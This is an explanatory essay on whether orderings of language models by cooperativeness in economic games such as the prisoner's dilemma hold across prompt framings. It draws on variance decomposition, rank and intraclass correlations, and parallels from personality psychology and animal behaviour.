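# Whether Some Language Models Stay More Cooperative Than Others When the Framing Changes

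## Games, framings and the cooperation rate

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and companies have begun to let them negotiate and buy on people's behalf, sometimes from or with another model. Researchers therefore want to know how readily these models cooperate. They study this mainly with games from economics, which are small situations where each player's reward depends on the other players' choices as well as their own.

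How often a model cooperates in such a game can depend on how the prompt describes the game. A claim that one model is more cooperative than another might therefore hold only for the wording tested. It might also hold more widely, because a change of wording can shift every model's cooperation rate without changing which model cooperates more.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the research uses one game. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, use the payoffs that Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made standard:

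| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 points each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 point each |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more either way, so a player who cares only about points will defect without needing to guess the other's choice. Two such players earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Other payoffs create the same dilemma as long as a lone defector earns the most, followed by players who both cooperate, players who both defect, and a lone cooperator.

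Repeating the game can give a selfish player a reason to cooperate, because defecting now may lead the other player to defect later. A player using the strategy called Grim, for example, cooperates until the other player first defects, and then defects forever. If the game has probability *w* of ending after each round, it lasts 1/*w* rounds on average. Against Grim, always cooperating earns an average of 3/*w* points. Always defecting earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an average of 4 + 1/*w*. Cooperating does at least as well when *w* is one half or less, meaning that there is at least an even chance of another round.

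The argument holds only if the players don't know which round is the last. If both know that it is round ten, neither can punish a defection in that round, so both should defect. Cooperating in round nine then can't secure cooperation in round ten, so both should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, extends to the first round. People follow this reasoning only partway. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that human cooperation in the final round typically settles between 10 and 20 percent.

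### Four other games

Chicken swaps the two lowest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is the worst result, like the crash between two drivers who both refuse to swerve, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is the best result for both players. The only reason to defect is doubt that the other player will cooperate, because cooperating alone gives the lowest payoff, while defecting always yields something.

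The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally. With four players and a multiplier of 2, each token in the pot returns half a token to its giver, so a player earns more by keeping a token, although the group would double its money if everyone gave everything. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports games with multipliers from 1.1 to 2.9. The ultimatum game is about fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

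### How a model plays

The experimenter has to turn the game into text. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) wrote one sentence for each cell of the payoff table, added a record of the rounds so far and ended by asking for a choice. After each round, they added both players' answers to the record and gave the model the longer prompt. Affonso adopted this structure of rules, history and question to test 25 models on 38 games. The opponent may be another model, a copy of the same model, or a simple program such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move.

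Pal and colleagues mostly test models without an opponent. They ask each model, fifty times per situation, what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round. The answers give five probabilities of cooperating, from which they can compute how the model would fare against any opponent.

A program then has to find the choice in the reply. Pal and colleagues make this easy by asking for a single character and no explanation, but models sometimes refuse or write something unreadable. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), the program asks up to two more times and then records a defection. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of models in high-stakes scenarios, counts an unreadable reply as a failure to pick the socially best action, which in a prisoner's dilemma is much the same as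 recording a defection. Under either rule, a model that often refuses will look less cooperative than its readable answers suggest. *Payoff scaling* allows such fallbacks in at most 2 percent of decisions in each collection run, so the distortion there can only be small.

A single answer is weak evidence of how cooperative a model is, because models choose their words partly at random. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how the program picks among them. At temperature 0 it picks the most likely piece, and at 1 it picks each piece with its assigned probability. A model that gives the cooperative answer a probability of 60 percent will therefore cooperate about six times in ten at temperature 1 but almost always at 0, where it would look the same as a model that gives that answer 95 percent. Affonso samples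 at temperature 1. Pal and colleagues set four of their five models to 0 (for GPT-5 they list a reasoning-effort setting instead) and still repeat every question, because the replies are not always identical even at 0.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the cooperation rate as cooperative decisions divided by all decisions, so a player who cooperates in seven of ten rounds has a rate of 70 percent. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) compute it over ten-round matches and run each condition thirty times.

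A model's cooperation rate depends on its opponent as well as its own strategy. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates in every round against a partner who always cooperates, but only in the first against one who always defects. Two models' rates are therefore easiest to compare when both have played the same opponents. This isn't the case when each model plays a copy of itself, because the two models then face different opponents.

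### Kinds of framing

A framing consists of the labels, the story, the display of the payoffs, the language and any further instructions used to present the game to the model. Experimenters vary all of these, and the variations have quite different effects.

The smallest framing change is to rename the moves. Pal and colleagues end their prompt with "Do you choose L or R?", where L is the cooperative move. Affonso draws at random from six neutral pairs of letters and shuffles the order of the options, so that a bias toward one letter or the first position is not mistaken for cooperation. Loaded labels convey what the moves mean, as in the moralized prompt of Ye and colleagues, where the second option reads "Exploit the other person for personal gain." Even the word "defect" is a hint, since the prisoner's dilemma probably appears many times in a model's training text. *How a Cooperative-Override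 Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to remove such hints step by step. The method starts with the game under its own name, then drops a statement of the equilibrium, switches to a neutral description, rescales the familiar payoffs, and finally replaces Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square.

Cover stories give the players roles and a setting. In one scenario from Cobben and colleagues, the speaker begins, "I am the defense minister of a mid-sized state," and asks whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recasts a public goods game as a "community project initiative" in which "community members" invest, without changing the mechanics.

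Payoffs can be given as numbers or described in words. Ye and colleagues use numbers, as in "If both defect: both receive 1". In the defense minister scenario, the model is told only that limiting weapons alone would be "by far my worst case". Cobben and colleagues compare three versions of their games: the story alone, the story with numbers, and the numbers alone.

The language of the prompt is also a framing. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* covers English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. In French, the closing question "Do you choose L or R?" would become "Choisissez-vous L ou R ?"

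Two other kinds of framing are addressed directly to the player. A goal instruction tells the model what to aim for. Pal and colleagues try nine such sentences, including "Think about winning" and "Think about fair outcomes". A persona prompt tells the model who to play and can be as short as "You are selfish", one of the two personas in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*.

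### Same game or different task

Some of these changes do not alter the game. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines a payoff-equivalent framing as one that presents the same moves and payoffs up to a known relabeling. For example, if the moves are called "Circle" and "Square", replacing "Circle" with "Cooperate" and "Square" with "Defect" recovers the original game. New labels, an accurate translation and a cover story with the same payoffs all meet this definition.

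Goal instructions are different because they change how much each outcome is worth to the player. "Try to get more points than the other agent" makes the lead count instead of the total. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both produce a lead of zero, a lone defector leads by 5, and a lone cooperator trails by 5. Defecting is still the better choice in a single round, but mutual cooperation is no longer better than mutual defection, so there is no reason to cooperate in a repeated game. Under "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare," a player who values the other's points at more than two-thirds of its own does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. A model that defects under the first instruction and cooperates under the second may simply be following instructions in both cases.

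The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" is a harder case. Game theory already assumes that aim, so in theory the sentence adds nothing. In practice, it rules out caring about the other player, which the bare rules allow. Ye and colleagues include a similar instruction in all three of their game wordings. The wordings can still be compared fairly because the goal never changes, but the cooperation rates do not show how the models play without a stated goal.

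Persona prompts mostly belong with the goal instructions, since "You are selfish" implies an aim. Ye and colleagues make the aim explicit in their strategic persona, which is "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff". But they also rewrite that persona as a bullet list and as a table, which changes only the presentation.

A small change in wording can change the game itself, not just its framing. Pal and colleagues use both "The interaction lasts 10 rounds" and "The interaction lasts at least 10 rounds", which describe different games because only the first specifies a last round and so allows backward induction. Hiding the payoffs may also change more than the framing, since a story can convey which outcome is better but hardly by how much. In a check by Cobben and colleagues, two people who read 30 of the stories without any payoff table agreed on the type of game in 26 of them, so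 the order of the outcomes seems to come across. But a story about autonomous weapons also involves deaths and accidents that no payoff table lists, and a model may weigh those too.

A framing can also keep every payoff but describe the risks misleadingly. The risk wording in Ye and colleagues calls cooperation "safer but vulnerable" and defection "riskier". Under the payoffs in the same prompt, defection is safer, because a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get none. A model that relies on the description therefore has different reasons to cooperate than one that relies on the payoffs.

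### The question, with invented numbers

Suppose two models, A and B, play the same prisoner's dilemma in two stories. When the players are neighbors sharing a garden, A cooperates in 80 percent of its choices and B in 55 percent. When they are rival firms setting prices, A cooperates in 45 percent and B in 20 percent. Both rates drop by 35 percentage points, which is a level shift, and A is still more cooperative than B.

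Two other models, C and D, cooperate 70 and 50 percent of the time in the garden framing. In the rival-firms framing, C drops to 25 percent and D to 40. Both rates fall here too, but D now cooperates more than C, and this reversal in order is called a crossover.

Each of the four models behaves differently in the two stories, so all would fail a test that requires identical behavior. A is more cooperative than B in both stories, so testing in either one is enough to choose between them. Which of C and D is more cooperative depends on the story.

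## What it means for an ordering of models to be stable

Models A and B kept their order when the story changed from the shared garden to the rival firms, while C and D switched order. All four cooperated less in the second story, so the drop alone can't explain why only one pair switched. A pair's order depends on how much one model dropped compared with the other.

### The parts of a cooperation rate

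Statisticians make this precise by writing every score as a sum. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain the sum for medical studies in which researchers measure the same people several times. With models in place of people and framings in place of measurements, it reads:

*cooperation rate = overall mean + model effect + framing effect + interaction + noise*

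The overall mean is the average over all models and framings. The model effect is the difference between a model's own average and the overall mean, and the framing effect is the difference between a framing's average and the overall mean. The interaction is the amount by which one model's reaction to one framing differs from that of the rest of the panel. Noise is whatever would change if the experimenter ran the same test again.

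The overall mean for A and B is 50 percent. The model effects are +12.5 points for A and −12.5 for B, and the framing effects are +17.5 for the garden and −17.5 for the rival firms. Adding the relevant effects to the mean gives all four rates exactly (for example, A in the garden is 50 + 12.5 + 17.5 = 80), so the interaction is zero.

For C and D, the overall mean is 46.25 percent, the model effects are only +1.25 and −1.25, and the framing effects are +13.75 for the garden and −13.75 for the rival-firms story. If these effects simply added together, C would cooperate in 61.25 percent of its choices in the garden and 33.75 percent in the rival-firms story. Its actual rates are 70 and 25 percent, so its interaction is +8.75 in the garden and −8.75 in the rival-firms story. D's interactions are the same size with opposite signs.

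The difference between two models' rates in a framing shows which model is ahead. Both rates include the overall mean and the framing effect, so these cancel, leaving only the differences in model effects and interactions, plus noise. A level shift therefore can't change the order, however large it is, as long as no rate reaches 0 or 100 percent. The difference in model effects puts C 2.5 points ahead of D in both stories. The interactions add 17.5 points in the garden story, giving C a lead of 20, and subtract 17.5 in the firms story, leaving it 15 behind. Apart from noise, every crossover is caused by interactions in this way.

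An interaction doesn't always produce a crossover, though. When *Corrupted by Reasoning* retold its public goods game as a community project, Llama-3.3-70B's contributions hardly moved, from 93.5 to 94.0 percent of the endowment. The contributions of OpenAI's o1-mini rose moderately but stayed far below Llama's. The two models reacted differently, so there seems to be some interaction, but the gap between them was much too wide for it to matter to the order. (The story version ran only once, against five runs of the original, so part of o1-mini's rise may be noise.)

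Repeated runs are the only way to tell interaction from noise. With a single run for each model and framing, the sum of the model and framing effects leaves an unexplained remainder in each rate that could be interaction or noise.

### Why invariance is more than a stable order needs

Within-model invariance across the whole panel guarantees a stable order, because if each model's cooperation rate is the same in every framing, all framing effects and interactions are zero. A stable order doesn't require invariance, since A and B keep their order without being invariant.

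The guarantee also needs every model to be invariant. Suppose one model cooperates 50 percent of the time under every framing, and another drops from 60 to 40 percent when the framing changes. Their order reverses even though the first model's rate stays the same. Unlike invariance, which is a property of a single model, an order depends on the whole panel, so adding one erratic model can make it unstable.

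Much of the research on how context affects language models measures only invariance. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, gave a values questionnaire to a version of ChatGPT after short conversations about unrelated topics such as chess or grammar. The topic significantly shifted its scores on all ten values, as did formatting the questions as computer code or a configuration file. An opening paragraph from Wikipedia about a music genre significantly shifted nine. This is strong evidence that the model was not invariant, but it isn't evidence for or against a stable order, because an order requires at least two models, and other models might have shifted in the same way.

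Adding each model's shift to its starting score gives the models' order after a framing change. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a personality questionnaire to four models and two agent systems before and after telling them, for instance, that they were in a bar or had lost their job. The main results are shifts from each system's baseline. On conscientiousness, the agent system AutoGen started at roughly 46 to 50 points out of 60, and GPT-4o-mini started at 44.7. In several locations AutoGen then lost nearly 20 points, while GPT-4o-mini typically lost around 2. The two must therefore have crossed over, with AutoGen dropping from above GPT-4o-mini to well below it. AutoGen was running on GPT-4o-mini, so the difference in reaction came from the software and instructions around the model.

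### Rank correlations

With more than a handful of models, it helps to have one number for how well two orders agree. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the models in each framing and take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. For *n* models without ties, the correlation is

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

where Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. In a small panel the measure is coarse. Two models can only produce 1 or −1, and with three models, a single swap between neighbors already lowers the correlation to 0.5.

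The correlation depends only on ranks, so it does not reflect shifts in the overall level of the scores or the size of the gaps between them. If two neighbors in the ranking trade places, it falls by the same amount whether they were 1 point apart or 40. Researchers can account for level shifts by also reporting how far the scores moved. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how novel the creatures are that models invent, does this for six wordings of its prompt, which form 15 pairs. For each pair it reports Spearman's correlation between the models' scores and the mean absolute difference, which is the average distance between a model's scores under the two wordings. In most pairs the rankings agreed more than chance would explain. The levels were less steady. One mean score was 5.16 under the original wording and ranged from 5.27 to 7.97 under the other five.

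A more direct way to measure agreement is to count the pairs of models whose order is inverted between framings. Kendall's tau turns this count into a correlation by subtracting the inverted pairs from the rest and dividing by the total number of pairs. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) counts inversions among six models, which form 15 pairs, across Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and English. For grammar, readability and fluency, tau was typically at least 0.5, which without ties means at most three inversions. For coherence, five pairs were inverted between Estonian and each of the other languages. The stability of an ordering can evidently depend on what is measured, so a claim of stability has to specify the measure.

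Kendall's *W* covers any number of framings at once. Suppose *m* framings each rank *n* models. Add up each model's ranks, and let *S* be the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average. Then

*W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))*

If two framings rank three models P, Q, R and a third ranks them P, R, Q, the models' rank totals are 3, 7 and 8. The average total is 6, so the sum of squared differences from it, *S*, is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, and Kendall's *W* is 0.78. *W* is 1 when all framings agree and 0 when the totals are all equal. *State of What Art?* (2024) applied *W* to language models by treating the wordings of an instruction as judges and the models as the items ranked, and concluded that rankings from a single wording are brittle.

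*W* is easy to misread, because it can't be negative. It relates to the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of framings through

*average ρ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)*

With two framings, a *W* of 0.5 means a correlation of zero, although it looks like moderate agreement. With five framings, zero correlation corresponds to a *W* of 0.2. *W* misses the same information as Spearman's correlation. Because it also pools the framings, a middling value could mean that the order differs slightly across all the framings or that one framing produces a very different order from the rest.

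### Intraclass correlations

Intraclass correlations use the rates themselves. They compare variances, which measure spread as the typical squared distance from an average. The variance of interest here is the spread of the model effects. Liljequist and colleagues describe two versions that differ in what they count as unwanted:

*consistency = model variance / (model variance + interaction and noise variance)*

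*absolute agreement = model variance / (model variance + framing variance + interaction and noise variance)*

The consistency coefficient leaves level shifts out, and the absolute agreement coefficient counts them against the models.

Three models might cooperate 80, 60 and 40 percent of the time in one framing and 50, 30 and 10 percent in another. Every model drops by 30 points, so the order is the same, Spearman's correlation is 1, and there is no interaction. The models' averages are 65, 45 and 25, with a variance of 400. The framings' averages are 60 and 30, with a variance of 450. Consistency is 400/400 = 1, and absolute agreement is 400/850, or about 0.47. An older coefficient, which assumes no level shift, is 0.28, but Liljequist and colleagues advise against it whenever a level shift is present.

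Two further invented panels show how the measures can part ways:

| Rates in the first framing | Rates in the second framing | Spearman | Consistency | Absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 60, 40 | 50, 30, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 80, 60, 40 | 30, 20, 10 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 90, 51, 50 | 90, 49, 50 | 0.5 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

In the panel that goes from 80, 60 and 40 to 30, 20 and 10, the models keep their order but the gaps between them shrink from 20 points to 10. This is an interaction, and it lowers the consistency coefficient even though no model has overtaken another, so a coefficient below 1 does not prove that a crossover occurred.

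The panel with the 90 percent model has the opposite problem. Two models trade places, but they were only a point apart, while the leader is 40 points ahead. Spearman's correlation gives the swap too much weight, and the intraclass correlations give it almost none. Without the leader, the consistency coefficient of the remaining pair would be −1, the lowest value possible with two framings. The result depends heavily on which models are in the panel, and one extreme model can make an order look stable when the order of all the others is arbitrary. Liljequist and colleagues note that values above 0.8 or 0.9 often count as good. But their theory assumes a random sample from a population, and researchers pick language models by hand, so a coefficient from one panel may not apply to another.

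Whether absolute agreement matters depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* illustrates this with ratings of photographs. If a researcher wants the most attractive faces in a set, one rater can give higher marks than another without causing a problem, provided both put the faces in the same order. If the researcher wants every face above a fixed score, the difference in marks matters. Similarly, someone choosing the more cooperative of two models needs only the order to be consistent, while someone who requires a model to cooperate at least 70 percent of the time needs the scores themselves to agree. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both coefficients, since a large gap between them indicates a level shift.

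*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) scored five models on 15 outcomes with five measuring instruments, and repeated each measurement five times to separate noise from differences that depend on the instrument. Noise made up 31.1 percent of the total variance. Differences between models on particular outcomes made up 2.7 percent where they persisted across instruments and 18.6 percent where they changed with the instrument. The second share is about seven times the first, so an ordering of the models on one outcome would probably have changed with a different instrument. The analysis can't show whether some models score higher overall, because standardizing the scores removed each model's average. Cooperation rates keep that average, so orderings based on them may well be more stable.

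### Reaction norms

Biologists who study animal personality have the same problem, and they graph it. The horizontal axis shows the conditions, such as water temperature or the number of predators, and the vertical axis shows a behavior, such as boldness. Each animal gets a line called its reaction norm. *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data* treats the height of the line as the animal's behavioral type and the slope as its plasticity, meaning how strongly it responds to the conditions. Dingemanse, Kazem and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioural reaction norms*, proposed studying the two together, as complementary facts about an individual.

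A language model's reaction norm can be plotted as a line, with framings on the horizontal axis and the model's cooperation rate on the vertical axis. A flat line means the rate is the same under every framing (invariance). Parallel lines mean the gap between models is the same under every framing (a pure level shift). If two lines cross (a crossover), the models' order reverses.

The biologists' standard for personality is close to the weaker one considered here, and it doesn't require animals to behave the same way in every situation. In *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, Dingemanse and Wolf (2010) plot the behavior of three animals across situations as lines with different slopes that never cross. They count this as consistent individual variation because the rank order holds. In nature, the lines can be close to parallel. *Regardless of personality, males show similar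 levels of plasticity in territory defense* reports that male poison frogs of different temperaments adjusted their defense to a similar degree. The lines can also spread apart. According to Dingemanse and Wolf, Ural owl mothers that defend the nest more aggressively on average also vary their aggression more.

How much the lines cross depends on how height and slope go together. Killen, Adriaenssens and colleagues (2016), in *Context dependency of trait repeatability and its relevance for management and conservation*, simulated 40 animals along a gradient, with the same average rise in all four of their scenarios:

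| Lines of the simulated animals | Correlation between the two ends of the gradient |
|---|---|
| All slopes equal | 1 |
| Higher lines rise more steeply | 0.93 |
| Slope unrelated to height | 0.65 |
| Lower lines rise more steeply | 0.13 |

The animals' average behavior is the same in every row, but the order of individuals is fully preserved in one row and nearly lost in another. Similarly, a framing's effect on language models' average cooperation rate can't tell us how it affects their order. The order is most likely to change when a framing shifts the least cooperative models the most. An appeal to fairness might do this if it raised their cooperation rates and left those of already cooperative models unchanged.

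The simulations also show that individual differences are hardest to detect where most lines cross, because the animals are most alike there. Models are likewise hard to rank under a framing in which they all cooperate at similar rates.

Most framings have no natural sequence, so the slope between a garden and a pair of firms is just the difference between two cooperation rates. The size of the stakes is an exception. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* multiplied the payoffs by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which changes the payoffs and not only the framing. As the stakes grew, some of the five models became more cooperative and others less, so their slopes had opposite signs. The panel's average cooperation rate stayed within a range of 15.4 percentage points, narrower than the ranges of three of the models, because movements in opposite directions partly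 canceled in the average. Opposite slopes are a clear interaction, but whether they produce crossovers depends on which models start out higher.

Killen and colleagues also warn about what they call pseudo-repeatability. If each fish lives in its own surroundings, stable differences between the surroundings can look like stable differences between the fish. Similarly, when each language model plays against a copy of itself, the order of the models may be stable partly because their opponents differ.

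### The order of models and the profile of one model

In psychology, "stability" can also mean ipsative stability, which is easy to confuse with a stable order. It concerns one person's profile over time, without comparison to anyone else. For example, a person may value tradition more than pleasure today and still do so in ten years.

*Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* (Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung, 2022) distinguishes four types of change, three of which match terms used here. Mean-level change is a shift in the group's average, like a framing effect. Individual differences in change are an interaction, since people change by different amounts. Rank-order change is a change in who scores higher than whom. The fourth type is change in a person's profile, meaning which of their traits are higher or lower than their others. The study followed American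 college students for about a year and a half, starting with 259 and ending with 150. Average scores barely changed, but individual students changed in different ways, and their rankings and profiles were much less stable than the averages.

The order of models can be stable without their profiles being stable, and vice versa. Suppose model E cooperates 80 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and contributes 60 percent in a public goods game, while F's figures are 60 and 40. In another framing, E's figures are 50 and 70, and F's are 30 and 50. The order is stable because E is ahead of F in both games and both framings, but each model's profile has flipped because its higher figure is now in the public goods game. If E instead drops to 50 and 30 while F stays at 60 and 40, both profiles stay the same but the order reverses in both games.

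High correlations in studies of a single model therefore don't show whether an ordering of models is stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rank 15 countries on various traits. The rankings correlated at 0.985 between two wordings and, for subjective traits, at 0.924 between the settings in which a company might deploy the model. Llama's ordering of the countries was very stable, but the correlations don't show whether it rates any country higher than another model would.

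*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), an early study of language models, used both notions. It tested 21 models from six families, all now several generations old. Each model first exchanged a few messages with a copy of itself that played a human user. The topic was telling jokes, writing a poem, correcting grammar, the Battle of Hastings or playing chess. The model then answered a 40-item questionnaire on the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include benevolence, power and tradition. For both kinds of stability, Kovač and colleagues computed Spearman correlations between each pair of topics and averaged them.

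Ipsative stability here is the correlation between the order of a model's ten values after one conversation topic and their order after another, with no persona assigned. It was 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, 0.73 for Qwen-72B, and 0.17 for Llama-2-70B, or 0.47 for Llama's chat version. In human studies, the corresponding figures are 0.66 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.59 between 20 and 28. The comparison favors the models, because the people had years to change between measurements, while only the conversation changed for the models.

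Rank-order stability needs a group of individuals, and Kovač and colleagues created one with persona prompts. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books, such as Gandalf and Gollum, and separately 50 famous people. The researchers measured stability as the correlation between the personas' order on a value, such as benevolence, after one topic and their order after another. The highest correlations were 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the famous people, both from Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The human figures are 0.57 and 0.66.

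As the exchange before the questionnaire grew from 3 to 43 messages, Mixtral's rank-order correlation for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15, while its ipsative stability stayed high. The characters all drifted toward a similar profile, which left little difference between them to rank. Rank-order stability was also weak in a behavioral task where the characters could give a beggar up to ten coins, with a best correlation of 0.31.

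These rank-order figures describe the order of characters played by a single model, not the order of models. A correlation of 0.43 measures how reliably Mixtral keeps characters such as Gandalf and Gollum in the same order, and it could be high or low whether or not Mixtral itself scores above Qwen on benevolence after every topic. The study does find that the Mixtral and Qwen families are generally more stable than Llama 2, but that ranks models by their stability, not their values. To test whether the order of models is stable, researchers would collect the models' answers without personas, rank all 21 on benevolence after each topic, and correlate those rankings.

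## What a stable ordering would show about a model

If a test found that the models ranked in the same order of cooperativeness under different framings, someone choosing between them could use the result without knowing the reason for it. Researchers usually want to explain the order too, and the obvious explanation is that the models differ in strategic disposition, a lasting tendency to cooperate, compete or share across situations.

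### From an order to a disposition

For cooperation, the argument runs as follows:

1. A strategic disposition contributes to a model's choices in every framing.
2. Framings move all models roughly alike.
3. So models with more of the disposition should cooperate more in each framing.
4. The order of the models does hold across a fair sample of framings.
5. Nothing else explains the order as well.
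6. So the models probably differ in their disposition to cooperate.

A disposition would produce a stable ordering, but other things might too, so a stable ordering alone doesn't prove that there is a disposition. In the same way, a doctor can't diagnose flu from a fever alone, because other illnesses also cause fever. The conclusion is only as strong as the reasons for ruling out the other explanations.

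A stable order is evidence that the model effects in the previous section's sum are large compared with the interactions. But a model effect includes everything that raises or lowers a model's cooperation across framings, and a disposition is only one possible contributor.

### The person-situation debate

Psychologists spent much of the twentieth century on the same argument about people. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes the underlying assumption that more conscientious people should behave more conscientiously than others in many kinds of situations. Researchers therefore checked whether people kept their rank from one situation to the next.

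In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of extraversion in 51 boys at a summer camp, and found that their ranking mostly did not hold from one situation to another. He used daily records of details such as how much of the time a boy talked at the table. Across 21 situations, the average correlation was about 0.14. If the boys' scores follow a bell curve, two boys picked at random would keep their order from one situation to another about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

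Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* made such results famous. Its best-known figure, which Mischel named the "personality coefficient", is a slightly different correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 between people's scores on a personality questionnaire and their measured behavior. Many psychologists read the book as an attack on the whole idea of personality and argued through the 1970s and early 1980s about whether the person or the situation matters more.

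In *Persons, behaviors and situations*, Funder (2009) argues that the debate is over and that personality traits are real. Richard Nisbett raised the upper limit on correlations between traits and behavior to 0.40 in 1980, and Funder points out that correlations of this size are stronger than they look. They are enough to get a yes-or-no prediction right 65 to 70 percent of the time, and some of the most famous demonstrations of the power of situations have effects no larger.

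### What averaging can and can't do

The most widely accepted reply to Mischel was that a single situation gives a poor measurement. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, a paper on the consistency of people's responses, reports that Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that measurements of several kinds of behavior become more reliable when averaged over more occasions. *The Origins of Reputation* reports that negotiators' personality likewise shows in their behavior across many negotiations but not in a single one.

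An old formula, the Spearman-Brown formula, predicts how much averaging helps. Suppose the correlation between any two single situations is *r*. Then the correlation between people's averages over *k* situations and their averages over *k* other situations of the same sort is

*R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

With *r* = 0.3 and ten situations, this is 3/3.7, or about 0.81. Even Newcomb's 0.14 gives 0.77 with 21 situations. The formula works because a person's general tendency pushes every situation's score in the same direction, while the effects specific to each situation partly cancel out.

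The averages are much less useful for predicting a single new situation. Their correlation with it is the square root of *r* times *R*, which for *r* = 0.3 gives:

| Situations averaged | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The correlation between the average and a new situation stays below 0.55, however many situations the average includes. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) compares averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is little help in forecasting tomorrow's weather. Similarly, a company choosing a model for one particular negotiation could use an average over ten framings to identify reliably which model cooperates more overall, and still often be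 wrong about which cooperates more in the framing it will use.

A psychologist may see a boy in a given situation only a few times, so a low correlation is partly due to noise. An experimenter can give a model the same prompt hundreds of times, which removes nearly all the noise but leaves any real differences in how models react to each framing. If well-measured cooperation rates still correlated at only 0.3 between framings, those differences would have to be the cause. Averaging over framings would hide them, so a ranking of models by average cooperation rate is weaker evidence for the argument than a ranking that holds in each framing.

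### Whether there is a disposition to find

Cooperation rates alone can't establish that something inside a model contributes to its choices in every framing. Funder warns that inferring a trait from behavior can be circular. An observer who sees a person dominate business meetings and infers a tendency to dominate business meetings has learned nothing. Inferring extraversion from a person's many friends is more interesting because it implies other things that may turn out to be false, such as a taste for loud music. Calling a model cooperative because it cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas explains nothing until the label predicts something else.

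In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked inside DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each of five personality traits, they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation. The feature they selected for agreeableness was active for 202 of the agreeable reactions and 45 of the disagreeable ones. After they reworded the text heavily, the counts were 224 and 64, so the feature seems to track meaning more than vocabulary. Artificially strengthening or weakening the selected features moved the model's choices toward or away from the traits in a separate, varied set of situations.

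This makes it more plausible that one internal quantity can influence choices in many framings. But the result shows what a feature can do when an experimenter manipulates it, which may be more than it does in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues also studied advice on everyday situations rather than games, and only in one fairly small model. To explain an ordering of models, they would need to measure the same disposition in several models, but features from different models have no common scale.

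The other place to look is in other games. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype'*, had 576 people make four decisions about helping others, each in a single round. In the dictator game, they divided a sum with someone who had no say. In the trust game, one player sends money, which grows on the way, and another decides how much to return; participants played both roles. They also chose how much to contribute to a public goods game. Separate games let them pay to punish others. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together, put the cooperation decisions in one group and the punishment decisions in another. Peysakhovich and colleagues concluded that people have a general and lasting inclination to give up something of their own to benefit others. A result of this kind would make "cooperative" more than a redescription,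 because a person's choice in one game helps predict their choice in another.

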